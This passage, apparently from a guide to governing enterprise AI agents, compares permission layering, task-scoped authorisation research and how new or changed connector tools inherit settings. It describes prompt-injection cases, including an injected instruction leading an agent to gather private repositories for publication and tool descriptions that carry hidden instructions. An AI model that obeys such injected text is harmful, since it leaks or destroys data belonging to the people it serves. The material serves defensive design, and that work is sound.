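One objection is that useful office work routinely needs the whole trifecta. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, suggests that people don't appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. The refund reply supports this view, because a support agent has to read what customers write, look up their records and answer them. Many jobs in sales and finance require the same combination.

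A company can sometimes restrict a capability without removing it. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's private details. A person confirms every booking, and the assistant visits only web addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it wrote itself. It can still find hotels, but it can't easily hide private data in an address.

Another option is to have a separate model read the untrusted text. In a design from *L3M* (2026), an agent sorts bug reports without opening them. A program gives each report to a fresh model with no files, tools or network access, asks it one question and converts the answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear". As long as timing and failures reveal nothing more, a malicious report can change only which of the three words reaches the main agent. This limits its influence to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per call.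 *Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a less strict design, in which one agent explores and passes limited hints to another that has privileges.

The support team could use the stricter design for common requests. The isolated model would classify a complaint as "late refund", "damaged item" or "other". The main agent would then look up the refund and send a standard reply to the address on the customer's account. An attacker could trigger the wrong standard reply but could not choose its contents or recipient. A person would still need to handle unusual complaints, because the three labels cannot describe them.

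Dividing the work between agents doesn't help if they can pass each other unrestricted text. In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), agents that each had information about only their own department broke the organisation's data rules at rates from 14% to 98%. A checker with the full list of data types, owners and permitted transfers could identify the violations.

For the remaining tasks, tracking can at least reduce how often a person has to approve something. Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The first agent required approval for every consequential call, and the others only for calls that failed a policy check. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the results were:

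| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Basic tracking | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| FIDES with an agent that plans around the policies | 59.1% |

Basic tracking also cut the total number of approvals in completed tasks from 48.2 to 32.4 without reducing the share of tasks completed. FIDES cut it to 18.8. The model is old, and newer ones may well complete more of the tasks. The security result depends more on Kolluri and colleagues' assumption that reviewers will stop calls that come from an attack, but in Yan's study, people often let unwanted actions through.

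Kolluri and colleagues' planning agent can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted data before the agent reads it. If an email contains ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. That saves time, but if the person overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, the agent can take every action that follows without separate approval. Endorsement therefore suits a short message from a known colleague better than a long document from a stranger.

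If the host can track sessions, the company can let the support agent send mail freely until the agent reads outside text. If not, outgoing mail should stay at "ask", except for standard replies that use the isolated reader. Payroll is a better candidate for static separation, since few payroll tasks require an agent to read mail from strangers.

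## Layering the rules and settling conflicts

Several settings may cover the same call. A session rule may tighten outgoing mail, the organisation may have a policy for the mail connector, each of the worker's roles may set its own level, and the worker may have a personal preference. The host has to combine these into one decision, and products do this differently, so the same settings can produce different permissions in two products.

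### Four rules for combining settings

The three permission states have a natural order: block < ask < allow. If min means the strictest of several settings and max the loosest, the common rules are:

| Rule | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection under a ceiling | min(*c*, *p*) | A lower-level setting *p* can narrow the ceiling *c* but not exceed it |
| Union across roles | max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ) | The loosest role decides |
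| Deny overrides | Block if any *r*ᵢ is block | One block is final |
| Most specific wins | *r*ₖ, where *k* is the matching rule with the narrowest scope | An exception replaces the default, whether it is looser or stricter |

If each tool can only be allowed or blocked, the first rule permits the intersection of the two sets of allowed tools, and the second permits their union.

"Deny overrides" needs a second rule for conflicts between "ask" and "allow". A product can apply the stricter one, which makes the whole rule min(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), or it can apply "allow". "Most specific wins" needs a definition of "specific", because two rules can overlap without either being narrower, such as a rule for one person in all services and a rule for all people in one service.

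### One employee, two answers

Suppose the example company has a payroll clerk who also covers the support desk, and so belongs to both the finance and support groups. The company's policy blocks support from payroll and sets reading payroll to "ask" for finance. Support can edit tickets freely, while finance has the default setting for editing them, which is also "ask".

| Call | Support | Finance | Loosest role wins | Strictest role wins |
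|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Edit a ticket | Allow | Ask | Allow | Ask |
| Read a payslip | Block | Ask | Ask | Block |
| Edit a payroll record | Block | Block | Block | Block |

If the loosest role wins, a clerk who joins the support group can do both jobs, whereas letting the strictest role win would take away the payroll access that the clerk's main job requires. But under the loosest-role rule, if somebody adds a salesperson to the finance group by mistake, that person's agent can read payslips after approval, despite the block on the sales group.

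"Most specific wins" gives the same result here as following the loosest role, because finance's rule covers only reading in payroll and support's rule covers the whole connector. If support's block named the payslip tool itself, the block would win.

### How Claude Enterprise resolves a call

As of early December 2026, Claude Enterprise combines several of these rules. Anthropic describes the order in which a tool's setting passes through the layers. For an organisation-wide tool policy *O*, role grants *R*₁ to *R*ₙ and a member's own setting *U*, the result is

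effective permission = min(*O*, max(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ), *U*)

Within each role, the most specific setting applies. Each tool then gets the most permissive grant across the member's roles. Claude compares this grant with the organisation's policy for the tool and uses the stricter of the two. The member can restrict the result further but cannot loosen it. For example, if the result is "Needs approval", the "Always allow" option disappears from the member's menu.

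If the organisation's policy for reading a payslip is "ask", the payroll clerk's permission is min(ask, max(block, ask)), which is "ask". The support role's block has no effect. Anthropic states this in its setup guide, and the role editor shows a warning when other roles grant the same connector at a different level.

Anthropic recommends a base role for everyone, with additional roles that add access for particular groups. If the base role followed the company's default and allowed reading in every service, the payroll blocks in the other four groups' roles would have no effect. The administrator should block payroll in the base role and grant it only in the finance role.

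Roles that seem unrelated to connectors can cause the same problem. A new role starts with every connector set to "Needs approval", so a role created only to give a few people web search also lets them use the payroll connector with approval, unless its creator changes that setting. Custom roles that existed before Anthropic enabled connector permissions for an organisation start with every connector set to "Always allow".

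A restriction that applies to everyone is safer in the organisation-wide policy, because no role can loosen it. The company's block on deletion belongs there, but the payroll block doesn't, because it would shut out finance too. The organisation-wide policy therefore has to allow everything that any role needs to allow. In the ticket system, it must allow writing so that support and engineering can edit freely, and the other three groups' roles have to set it back to "ask".

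This arrangement works only for members with the role "Custom". Members with the built-in User role have access to every enabled connector, subject to the organisation-wide policy. If the company carefully designed custom roles but left the sales team on the User role, the payroll ceiling of "ask" would be the only Claude setting limiting their agents' access to the payslips, though the payroll system's own access rights would still apply.

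Other settings in Claude Enterprise follow different rules, so a reviewer has to check the rule for each kind of setting. If any of a member's roles restricts the mobile app, the restriction applies ("deny overrides"). An individual spending limit replaces a group limit, even if the group limit is lower ("most specific wins"), but the organisation's overall limit still caps spending. In Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, a separate organisation setting requires approval for tools that can write, and roles cannot override it.

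When a tool is blocked, members see the same message whether the limit comes from the organisation or a role, so they cannot tell which one it is. An administrator has to compare the organisation's limits with the role's to find out.

### ChatGPT's separate checks

In ChatGPT, role access determines who can use an app, action settings determine what the app can do, and permission settings determine when ChatGPT asks. OpenAI treats the service provider's approval and OAuth scopes as further checks. A call is possible only if

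role access ∧ enabled action ∧ provider's authorization

all hold, where ∧ means "and". The permission setting then decides whether a possible call has to wait for a person.

These checks test different things, so passing one does not satisfy another. Suppose the support team wants ChatGPT to send mail through Outlook. Even after the company's Microsoft administrator approves the necessary permission, ChatGPT cannot send mail until a ChatGPT administrator enables the send action, and the workers may then have to reconnect their accounts. The two administrators may be different people who each see only part of the configuration. Content that ChatGPT has already synced needs a separate review, since limits on live actions may not cover it.

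Conflicts can still occur within a check. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, permissions from ordinary roles add up, much as they do in Claude. For many features, a role can be set to On, Off or Default, and Default uses the workspace's setting. If the clerk's support role turns web search off but the finance role leaves it at Default, the clerk still has web search whenever the workspace setting is on. If both roles turn it off, the clerk loses it even if the workspace setting is on. The workspace setting therefore applies only to roles that don't specify their own, whereas Claude's organisation-wide policy limits what any role can allow.

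Lockdown Mode, a special role, is an exception to the additive rule. It can restrict web search, agent mode and some app behaviour even if an ordinary role grants them. A company can use it for these features when a role-level restriction must override other grants.

Users' own app permissions do not override workspace policies. These settings cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but the person who builds a Workspace Agent sets its available actions and approvals, so a reviewer has to check each agent separately.

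### Name patterns in Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for operating cloud systems. Its administrators write rules as patterns that match tool names and, for command tools, their arguments. For example, `bash(az * delete *)` matches Azure commands that contain the word "delete". According to Microsoft, the agent checks global "deny" rules first, then "allow" rules from any level, then global "ask" rules.

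Under this order, "allow" beats "ask", and any user can add an "allow" rule for one conversation. Suppose the company asks before every write, and an engineer chooses to allow a particular write tool:

- In Claude, min(ask, allow) gives "ask", so the approval stays.
- In Azure SRE Agent, the engineer's "allow" rule matches first, so the call runs at once.

Microsoft presents this as a way for users to skip approval for a tool they have already validated. This is convenient for an engineer repairing a system at night, but it prevents an administrator from using a global "ask" rule for approvals that must always happen. The rule also has no effect in Autonomous mode, which approves such calls automatically. Mandatory approval requires a hook, which is a script or model that evaluates each call before the ordinary rules apply. If a hook returns "ask", a person has to approve the call in either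 mode.

A hook can also loosen the policy by returning "allow", which overrides even a global "deny" rule. A reviewer who reads only the "deny" rules could therefore miss an exception to the strictest one. Only the agent's administrators can create hooks, and the system logs each override.

Calls that match no rule run without approval unless the connector or the tool itself requires it. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. An administrator can get closer to fail-safe defaults with a global "ask" rule that uses the pattern `*`, which matches every tool. In Review mode, calls to any tool without an "allow" rule then wait for a person's approval. Denying everything and allowing a few tools would not work, because "deny" always takes precedence.

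The patterns also miss some relevant tools. The prefix `bash` covers several command tools but not the one that runs Python code. If an administrator banned deletion only in `bash`, a Python script could still delete the same resource until the administrator wrote another rule for the Python tool.

### Snowflake's session scopes

Snowflake, a cloud data platform company, limits what agents can do without changing their users' roles. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) announced the administrator-managed version of this feature on 3 September. A restricted session scope applies only while an agent is active, and the agent can use only the privileges that both the scope and the user's roles allow.

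In an example from Snowflake, an administrator lets agents read data throughout the account but write only to a database called `AGENT_SANDBOX`. An analyst with permission to edit the production tables can still edit them, but the analyst's agent can only read them. The agent can write to the sandbox if the analyst can write there too. This is a function rule with an exception for one location, and it takes only a few lines because the platform can check both the type of operation and the object. Several of Snowflake's early customers chose this pattern.

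It protects the production tables from damage but does little for confidentiality, since the agent can still read everything its user can. Snowflake's example therefore also blocks the role that reveals masked personal data. Snowflake's *Agent identity* explains that an administrator can also write a masking policy that hides a sensitive column whenever an agent is active, even if the user's role allows access to it.

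Users can add their own scope to a session with CoCo, Snowflake's coding agent. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, the platform then allows only what both the user's scope and the administrator's permit. The agent cannot remove the restriction, and the user must start a new session to clear it. But as in Claude, a block may not work if the same access is available another way. The scope's lists cover only roles that the user holds directly, so if the user blocks a role by name but also has it through another role, its privileges remain available.

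In Snowflake, a session policy that an administrator attaches to a user replaces the account's policy, according to *Managing session policies*. A looser scope in the user's policy would therefore lift the account-wide limit for that person, even though the user can't lift it through session settings.

### Fitting permissions to one task

All of these layers describe what a person or an agent may do in general, so the clerk's agent still has access to payslips while it answers a support ticket. Snowflake argues that static roles suit people, whose work is fairly predictable, better than agents, whose needs change with every request. Several research designs therefore calculate a smaller set of permissions for each task. MiniScope limits the OAuth scopes the agent can use, PAuth limits the exact calls it can make, and elastic least privilege also limits how long it holds its access.

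Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start with each service's published list of which scopes authorise which methods. The agent submits its planned calls, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. If *x*ₛ is 1 when the solver chooses scope *s* and 0 when it does not, the solver minimises

∑ cost(*s*) × *x*ₛ

while requiring at least one sufficient scope for every call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorises. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always work, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 methods have more than one possible route to authorisation.

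MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scopes the agent lacks. The user can grant them for one operation, for the session or permanently. MiniScope holds the user's real credentials itself and checks every call. If a task only requires reading messages but an email contains an instruction to delete them, the agent's new plan requires a broader scope, and MiniScope asks the user to approve it.

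Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It added 1% to 6% to the running time. When language models were given the same plans and scope lists, leading models of 2025 agreed with MiniScope's solver in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models agreed in 20% to 34%. This comparison favours MiniScope because the solver's answer is counted as the correct one. Newer models would probably do better.

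The solver's answer is also the smallest only by the measure in its cost function. Xu points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the answer is unique. In the BigQuery example, the read-only grant includes more methods across all services, so a solver that minimized that count would instead choose the grant that lets the agent delete data. An administrator who cares more about damage than disclosure would need a different cost function.

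Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the tools they offered, and found six connectors that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only the ability to read mail, but its permissions covered 50 methods, including ones that modify and delete mail, when a grant covering 32 would have been enough. The vendors may have changed these connectors since, but an administrator can repeat the comparison for any connector whose requested permissions are public.

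MiniScope doesn't restrict what the agent does within a scope. Once the user has approved sending mail, an injected instruction can change the recipient. PAuth, which Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose, addresses this by authorising a call together with its arguments. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the balance exceeds $1,000:

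1. The user signs the text of the task, and the system sends it to the card company and the bank.
2. A language model at each server translates the text into a restricted form of code. Ordinary software then works out which call that server should expect.
3. The card company returns a balance of $1,200 with a digital signature that also records where the figure came from.
4. The bank verifies the signature, divides the balance by four and accepts a payment of exactly $300 to the card account. For a payment of $301, or one to somebody else, it asks the user.

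Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. PAuth would have stopped to ask the user about all 634 calls. When the task descriptions contained every necessary detail, all 100 tasks ran without a prompt to the user. With the original descriptions, only 71 did. The other 29 descriptions left something out or referred to a file. For example, a request to update the rent didn't give the new amount.

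The support team would probably see many prompts, because PAuth cannot predict text that a model composes. A personal reply to a complaint, for example, would not match any expected call. PAuth suits payments and other calls whose arguments follow from the request or from trusted records. Every participating service also has to read the user's task and run a language model on it, unless the company operates a trusted proxy that does this for it.

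Elastic least privilege is at an earlier stage. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that an agent start with a small baseline of access and borrow more within an envelope that its owner has set. Each loan expires, after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in their example. While it lasts, it draws on a budget that refills slowly. The cost per minute is

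*s* × ∑ *h* × *w*

where the sum covers everything the agent has borrowed. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how many of the properties in Meta's Rule of Two the session has acquired. It is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the remaining budget.

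The agent sees these costs when it plans. In a worked example, an agent fixing software borrows read access first, adds write access once it has found the fault, and returns both when it finishes, which costs 93 units. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 3 × (1 + 3) × 20 = 240 units.

In a second example, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtains access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too low for another, but the rule against the third property stops it from publishing anything. The budget helps less, because an agent can copy a repository in seconds. Both examples come from a small simulation with chosen parameters, and whether real agents would respond to the budget deductions remains untested.

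### Whether task permissions replace standing groups

Standing groups may seem unnecessary if a system can work out what each task needs. The strongest argument for replacing them is that an attacker can use any permission an agent holds between tasks. Noyan makes a similar point about static credentials, which give an agent every tool its role might need. Splitting permissions more finely has limits, because no list of scopes can include "a quarter of my balance".

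Microsoft (2026) recommends that each agent have its own identity, a named owner, and roles that cover only the resources its tasks need. People can review these roles before the agent runs, whereas permissions that a system calculates for each task don't exist until the task begins. An auditor who asks which agents can delete files needs an answer that also covers future tasks.

Most proposals for task permissions keep a layer of standing rules. Sharma and colleagues intend PAuth to replace OAuth scopes, but they expect administrators to keep general limits such as a $500 cap on payments. The cap alone would permit a $499 payment when the user had asked for $100, and PAuth alone would permit a $5,000 payment if the user requested it. Noyan's design places a role-based limit on the system that predicts what each task needs. Elastic least privilege leaves existing roles unchanged and controls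 the credentials the agent receives under them.

Task permissions should therefore sit beneath the standing groups for now. In the notation for Claude, a task limit *T* would be one more term:

effective permission = min(*O*, max(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ), *T*, *U*)

The groups still limit the damage if the system makes *T* too loose, but if it makes *T* too strict, the agent has to ask for permission or the task fails. Both errors are likely. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models inferred the permissions for a task but omitted some that it needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could request a broader task than the user intended.

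The remaining disagreement is about how broad the standing groups can safely be once task limits exist. The evidence doesn't yet support giving everyone broad roles and relying on the task limits, even though this would save the work of maintaining exceptions. The tests of MiniScope and PAuth used synthetic or simulated tasks. Surapani and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and propose measuring wrongly refused calls, the burden on users and delays, as well as attacks prevented.

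Confirming requests could be a considerable burden on users. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. Users who tire of the prompts can choose "Always allow", which turns a task permission back into a standing one that no administrator has reviewed. A company that adopts such a system should make these standing permissions expire.

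Records of task permissions can also help improve the groups. Under elastic least privilege, if an agent borrows the same access in enough of its recent tasks, the system proposes adding that access to the baseline. It also proposes removing access that goes unused. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use shows that the agent needs the access but not that permanent access is safe.

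## Setting what new tools and services inherit

The settings so far cover tools that someone has already sorted. Vendors keep adding tools, so a policy also needs an inheritance rule, which sets the permission a new tool or connector receives. If nobody chooses a rule, the product's default applies. The rule is easy to overlook when a company groups permissions by function. If the illustrative company adds a thirteenth connector, its function default needs no new settings, so the connector's tools can go live without anyone deciding what permissions they should have.

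### Four events to plan for

Suppose the marketing team asks for a thirteenth connector, to a service that manages the company's events. A new connector raises the most questions, because somebody has to decide whether agents may use the service at all, which staff groups get it, whose account it uses and which permission each class of tools starts with. It may also complete a harmful combination. The events connector holds guests' private details, takes in guests' replies and sends invitations, so it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself.

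When an existing connector gains a new tool, the service's earlier approval may have been for the whole service or only for the tools it had at the time. For example, the company lets support and engineering edit tickets without approval. If the ticket vendor adds a tool called `bulk_update_tickets`, that exception would cover it, even though the person who granted the exception was thinking of one ticket at a time. By contrast, the company wants its payroll block to cover every tool that payroll ever adds. Exceptions that tighten the default should therefore extend to new tools, while exceptions that loosen it should not.

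A tool keeps its name when the vendor changes it, so a policy that lists tools by name still applies the old permission. The vendor may have corrected a typo in the description, added an argument such as `permanent: true`, or replaced the code behind an unchanged definition. Shen and colleagues' catalogue of threats includes a server that passes its first audit and then changes its behaviour. An inheritance rule has to specify which changes suspend the old permission and what the agent can use during the suspension.

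A vendor may merge two connectors when a company has allowed one and blocked the other. The merged connector could take the stricter setting or the looser one, keep each tool's earlier setting, or start with everything off. It may also request a token that covers both services, so existing sign-ins need attention. GitHub made the same kind of change on a smaller scale when it replaced four review tools with one. A rule that named any of the old tools would have stopped matching.

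### The rules that products use

As of November 2026, when an administrator of Atlassian's MCP server allows reading, writing or searching in the permissions table, Atlassian automatically applies the same access to permissions of that kind that it adds later. Users get the new permissions at once, without requiring an administrator's review. Ticking the row's checkbox turns this on, though an administrator can change it under "Edit details". An administrator who allows writing so that agents can edit Jira tickets may therefore also allow writing in the next app Atlassian adds.

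ChatGPT has separate rules for apps and for the actions within them. OpenAI generally leaves new plugins and apps off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces and on in Business ones. When an existing app gains new actions, an administrator can enable all of them, enable only those that read, or disable them all. Disabling new actions doesn't affect those already on. Some apps lack this setting, so the administrator can control only who may use them.

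Cassidy, which makes agents for workplaces, offers the same three choices. Its middle option turns on new read actions and leaves every other new action off. This is safer than turning off only new write actions, because an action that is neither a read nor a write stays off.

In Claude Enterprise, services are available only after an owner adds them. According to Anthropic, the "All connectors" row in each role sets the permission level for every connector the company adds later. New roles start at "Needs approval", but older ones may still be at "Always allow". An employee with even one such role gets new connectors at that level, unless the organisation-wide policy is stricter. A company that has not reviewed its older roles may therefore be allowing new connectors automatically without having chosen to.

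If a Claude role sets one permission level for a whole connector, that level applies to every tool on it. An administrator who has set each tool separately should test what happens when the connector gains a tool, rather than assume the new tool will be turned off by default.

Power Platform's data policies work differently, because they control which connectors can share data. An administrator chooses a default group for new connectors that Microsoft adds to the platform. Microsoft recommends making Non-Business the default and reassigning connectors after a review. With this default, people can use a new connector immediately, but not together with anything in the Business group. This protects the company's file store if it is in Business, but it doesn't protect the connectors in Non-Business. If the company has put its mail in Non-Business to keep it away from the files, a new connector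 can exchange data with the mail from its first day.

Making Blocked the default group does not block every new connector. Connectors that Microsoft does not let administrators block go to Non-Business instead, and Microsoft notes that many of these now support MCP. Microsoft designed its later advanced connector policies to close this gap. Its release plan describes an allowlist that lets administrators block any connector and blocks new ones by default. *Control 1.4*, a guide to governing the platform, adds that the allowlist also covers individual actions, but that administrators also need a feature called Managed Environments to block the formerly unblockable connectors.

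These policies covered only certified connectors and were off until an administrator turned them on, according to itelio's copy of the notice. Microsoft has disabled the feature for now, so the older groups still determine what a new connector inherits.

| Product | New connector or app | New tool on an existing connector |
|---|---|---|
| Atlassian's MCP server | Live if the setting for future additions is on | Live if the setting for future additions is on |
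| ChatGPT | Generally off in Enterprise and Edu, on in Business | All on, reads on, or all off, where the app offers the choice |
| Claude Enterprise | Takes the level in each role's "All connectors" row once an owner adds it | Takes the connector's level, if one level covers the whole connector |
| Power Platform data policies | Goes to the default group, usually Non-Business | Stays in the connector's group |
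| Power Platform advanced connector policies (currently disabled) | Blocked | Blocked unless an administrator allows it |

### The thirteenth connector

The events connector has 20 tools, of which 13 read, 4 write, 2 send outside and 1 deletes. Suppose the deletion tool is called `refresh_guest_list`. It removes guests who have not replied, but its name suggests that it only fetches the latest list, and the vendor has labelled it read-only. The table compares what goes live with the correct label and with the vendor's label.

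| Inheritance rule | Live with the correct label | Live with the wrong label | Can an agent delete guests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 20 | 20 | Yes, in both cases |
| Reads only | 13 | 14 | Only with the wrong label |
| Block all | 0 | 0 | Not until somebody approves the tool |
| The company's function default | 13 freely, 6 after approval | 14 freely, 6 after approval | Only with the wrong label |

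Under "allow all", the label makes no difference, because the deletion tool is enabled however it is labelled. The wrong label does the most harm under the two moderate rules, which administrators are most likely to choose. The company's block on deletion doesn't stop the mislabelled tool, even when set as an organisation-wide ceiling, because it applies only to tools labelled as deletion.

Such a mistake is fairly likely. At the rate of undeclared side effects that Shi and colleagues found in public servers, about 2.8% of tools, the chance that at least one of 13 tools has one is

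1 − (1 − 0.028)¹³ ≈ 31%

This assumes that faults are independent, but they cluster on a minority of servers, so a typical connector is less likely to have one and a careless vendor's connector may have several. A commercial events service may also be better maintained than the servers in that study.

If the review is superficial, "block all" only postpones the problem. A reviewer who gives blanket approval to every tool labelled "read" allows the same 14 tools a week later. At five minutes each, checking those 14 properly takes 70 minutes, and checking all 20 takes 100 minutes.

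A narrower token gives better protection than the label. If the events service offers a read-only scope, it will reject `refresh_guest_list` calls made with a read-only token, even if the host permits them. It would also reject calls to the four write tools and the two that send invitations, so this works only for people who only need to read. If the host can hold two connections to the same service, the company can give most staff the read-only one and marketing the other.

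The function default also gives the connector to too many people. Only marketing asked for the service, but the default makes its 13 read tools available to all five staff groups. Of the 65 resulting combinations of tool and group, the 52 outside marketing add risk and no benefit.

### Tools that change after approval

How ChatGPT handles a changed tool depends on where the tool comes from. For a server that the company connects itself, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs, taken when an administrator first approves the connection. The developer's later changes have no effect until an administrator refreshes the list and publishes the update. New actions then start disabled, and changes to existing actions appear as a diff against the approved version.

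When OpenAI introduced these controls in November 2025, modified actions kept their earlier state, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). An action that was on before the refresh stayed on with its new definition, so the diff is useful only if the administrator reads it before publishing.

ChatGPT does not notify administrators that an app needs review. If the server differs too much from the snapshot, calls can fail, and the error message doesn't include a prompt to update. Compatible changes, such as a new optional argument on the server, may cause no error. Someone therefore has to refresh each custom server on a schedule, or the first sign of a change may be a complaint from a worker whose task has failed.

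A snapshot also records only the tool's definition. If the events vendor changes the code so that `archive_event` erases events older than a year, the name, description and inputs can stay the same, leaving the diff empty. Detecting the change requires testing the tool again on a test account, or using a token that lacks permission to erase events.

For plugins in its public directory, OpenAI itself decides whether new and changed tools become available. According to *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI scans each developer's server daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. If the checks flag a change, the tool keeps its previously approved definition. New tools stay unavailable until OpenAI approves them, and removals take effect after a scan.

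The directory's earlier rule required a new version and another review for any change to tool names, descriptions, inputs or the tool list. jbrodriguez learned this after asking, in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, why a small change to a tool's description had not appeared in ChatGPT. The newer process gets corrections to users faster, but automated checks cannot account for what one customer considers sensitive, so a tool that starts returning guests' home addresses might pass them all. Where an app offers the setting for new actions, an administrator can at least keep new tools off after OpenAI approves them.

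Many hosts have no snapshot. As *Attested Tool-Server Admission* points out, the typical host offers the model every tool that a server lists, so admitting a server also admits whatever tools it adds later. The paper proposes two checks in the host:

1. The server publishes a signed statement of its identity and of how sensitive the data it handles may be. The host first checks that the signer's key is in a fixed set of trusted keys and that the signer has authority to vouch for that level. It then verifies the signature and, last, checks that the level is high enough for the task.
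2. The host keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server. It refuses a call to any other tool before it sends anything over the network.

In the paper's example, an agent connects to Google's Gmail server with a list of permitted tools for reading and drafting email. If Google added a tool that deleted every message, the agent could not call it until an administrator put it on the list, even if it received an injected instruction to do so. Google does not publish the signed statement, so the host relies on a signed record that its own operator created. Other companies can adopt the closed list the same way, without waiting for vendors to sign anything.

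In a test, a language model produced 27,025 distinct disguised names for forbidden tools, and the host refused them all, as expected of a host that accepts only exact matches. The result is evidence that the code works, but whoever writes the list still has to choose the right tools. A list of names also doesn't catch a tool that changes while keeping its name, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

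A company can address part of that problem with a short script that fetches the current tool definitions every day, compares them with the reviewed copies already in the inventory, and reports any difference in the description, inputs or annotations. Even changes in wording matter, because the model reads the description and a malicious one can contain instructions.

### When two connectors become one

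When OpenAI merged its Docs, Sheets and Slides apps into Google Drive on 25 March 2026, people who had already connected the separate apps could keep using them, while new users could connect only Google Drive. For a time, two colleagues with the same role could reach the same spreadsheet through different apps with different settings, and a reviewer had to check both.

In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, the new actions were off by default. This prevented Drive from gaining powers unnoticed, but it did not prevent disruption. Each enabled action needs a matching Google scope, and a Google administrator may have to authorise the new scopes. Until then, new users may be unable to connect to Drive, even for actions the company approved long ago. OpenAI advises administrators to authorise scopes for every action in the app or turn off the actions they don't want to authorise. When employees are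 locked out, the quick solution is to authorise everything, but that would give each connected account's token more access than some staff need.

Merging apps can also remove a restriction without anyone editing it. Suppose a company had blocked the separate Sheets app for its sales team but allowed Google Drive. Once Sheets becomes part of Drive, the block no longer applies to anything, and the spreadsheet actions follow the Drive settings. If those actions are on by default in the workspace, the sales team's agents can now edit spreadsheets.

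When two connectors merge, the safest approach is to keep the earlier setting for any tool that clearly still exists, use the stricter setting where two conflict, and leave everything else off. Products may not offer this, so before the merger takes effect, an administrator should list every exception that names either connector and rewrite it for the new one.

### When the vendor changes the settings by mistake

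Inherited settings can also change when no new tool is added. In 2026, OpenAI found that ChatGPT had automatically disabled write actions for some workspace connectors. OpenAI told administrators in a notice that they could turn the actions back on manually while it worked on a fix. Pingoru's *Partial Disruption of ChatGPT Workspace Connector Write Actions* (2026) dates this notice to 29 April and the final one, which reported full recovery, to 5 May.

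This fault gave agents no additional access, but it stopped some of their work, such as updating tickets. Repairing it could have given them too much access. An administrator with no record of the earlier settings would have had to guess which write actions to restore, and turning on all of them would have been the fastest way to end the complaints. A dated export of the settings removes the need to guess.

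In an earlier incident, on 2 October 2025, an internal data update caused all Enterprise and Edu workspaces to inherit a highly restrictive role, according to OpenAI's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025). The role took precedence over existing permissions, and some users lost search, agent mode, MCP connectors and other features. In some workspaces, however, the recording feature ChatGPT Record became available even though it had been off.

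OpenAI detected the problem after 41 minutes and restored everything in about six and a half hours. People are likely to complain only about the features that disappeared, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults.

### Automatic inheritance or review first

The best argument for automatic inheritance is that reviews create a lot of work. Between 11 and 27 March 2026, OpenAI's release notes record new scopes or actions for at least nine business apps: Outlook Email, Outlook Calendar, SharePoint, Teams, Google Drive, Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox. An Enterprise company that used them all would have had nine apps to review in 17 days, some of them involving a second administrator on the Microsoft or Google side. With automatic inheritance, each new tool gets the same treatment as the rest of its class on the day it arrives, without waiting for a review.

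Delay also encourages people to work around the policy. An employee who cannot use the events service at work might connect the company account to a personal ChatGPT workspace, where none of the company's settings apply. If an Enterprise customer requests it, OpenAI can stop accounts under the customer's verified email domain from making new connections to supported apps outside the customer's authorised workspaces. This does not remove existing connections, so a company that plans to review tools first should request the restriction early.

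Microsoft's experience supports reviewing new tools before people can use them. New Power Platform connectors used to be available immediately to everyone who built apps. Microsoft acknowledged in *New connectors disabled by default in GCC High and DoD* that administrators had to monitor the platform constantly and update their policies after the fact. In early 2022, it disabled new connectors by default in two of its clouds for the US government. It still recommends that ordinary customers put new connectors in the Non-Business group, which lets people use them before anyone has reviewed them.

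New actions can go well beyond what an administrator originally approved. On 8 April 2026, less than a month after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draft emails in Outlook, the Outlook apps gained actions for sending mail from shared mailboxes and deleting events from shared calendars. An administrator who had agreed to drafting would probably want to consider the new actions separately.

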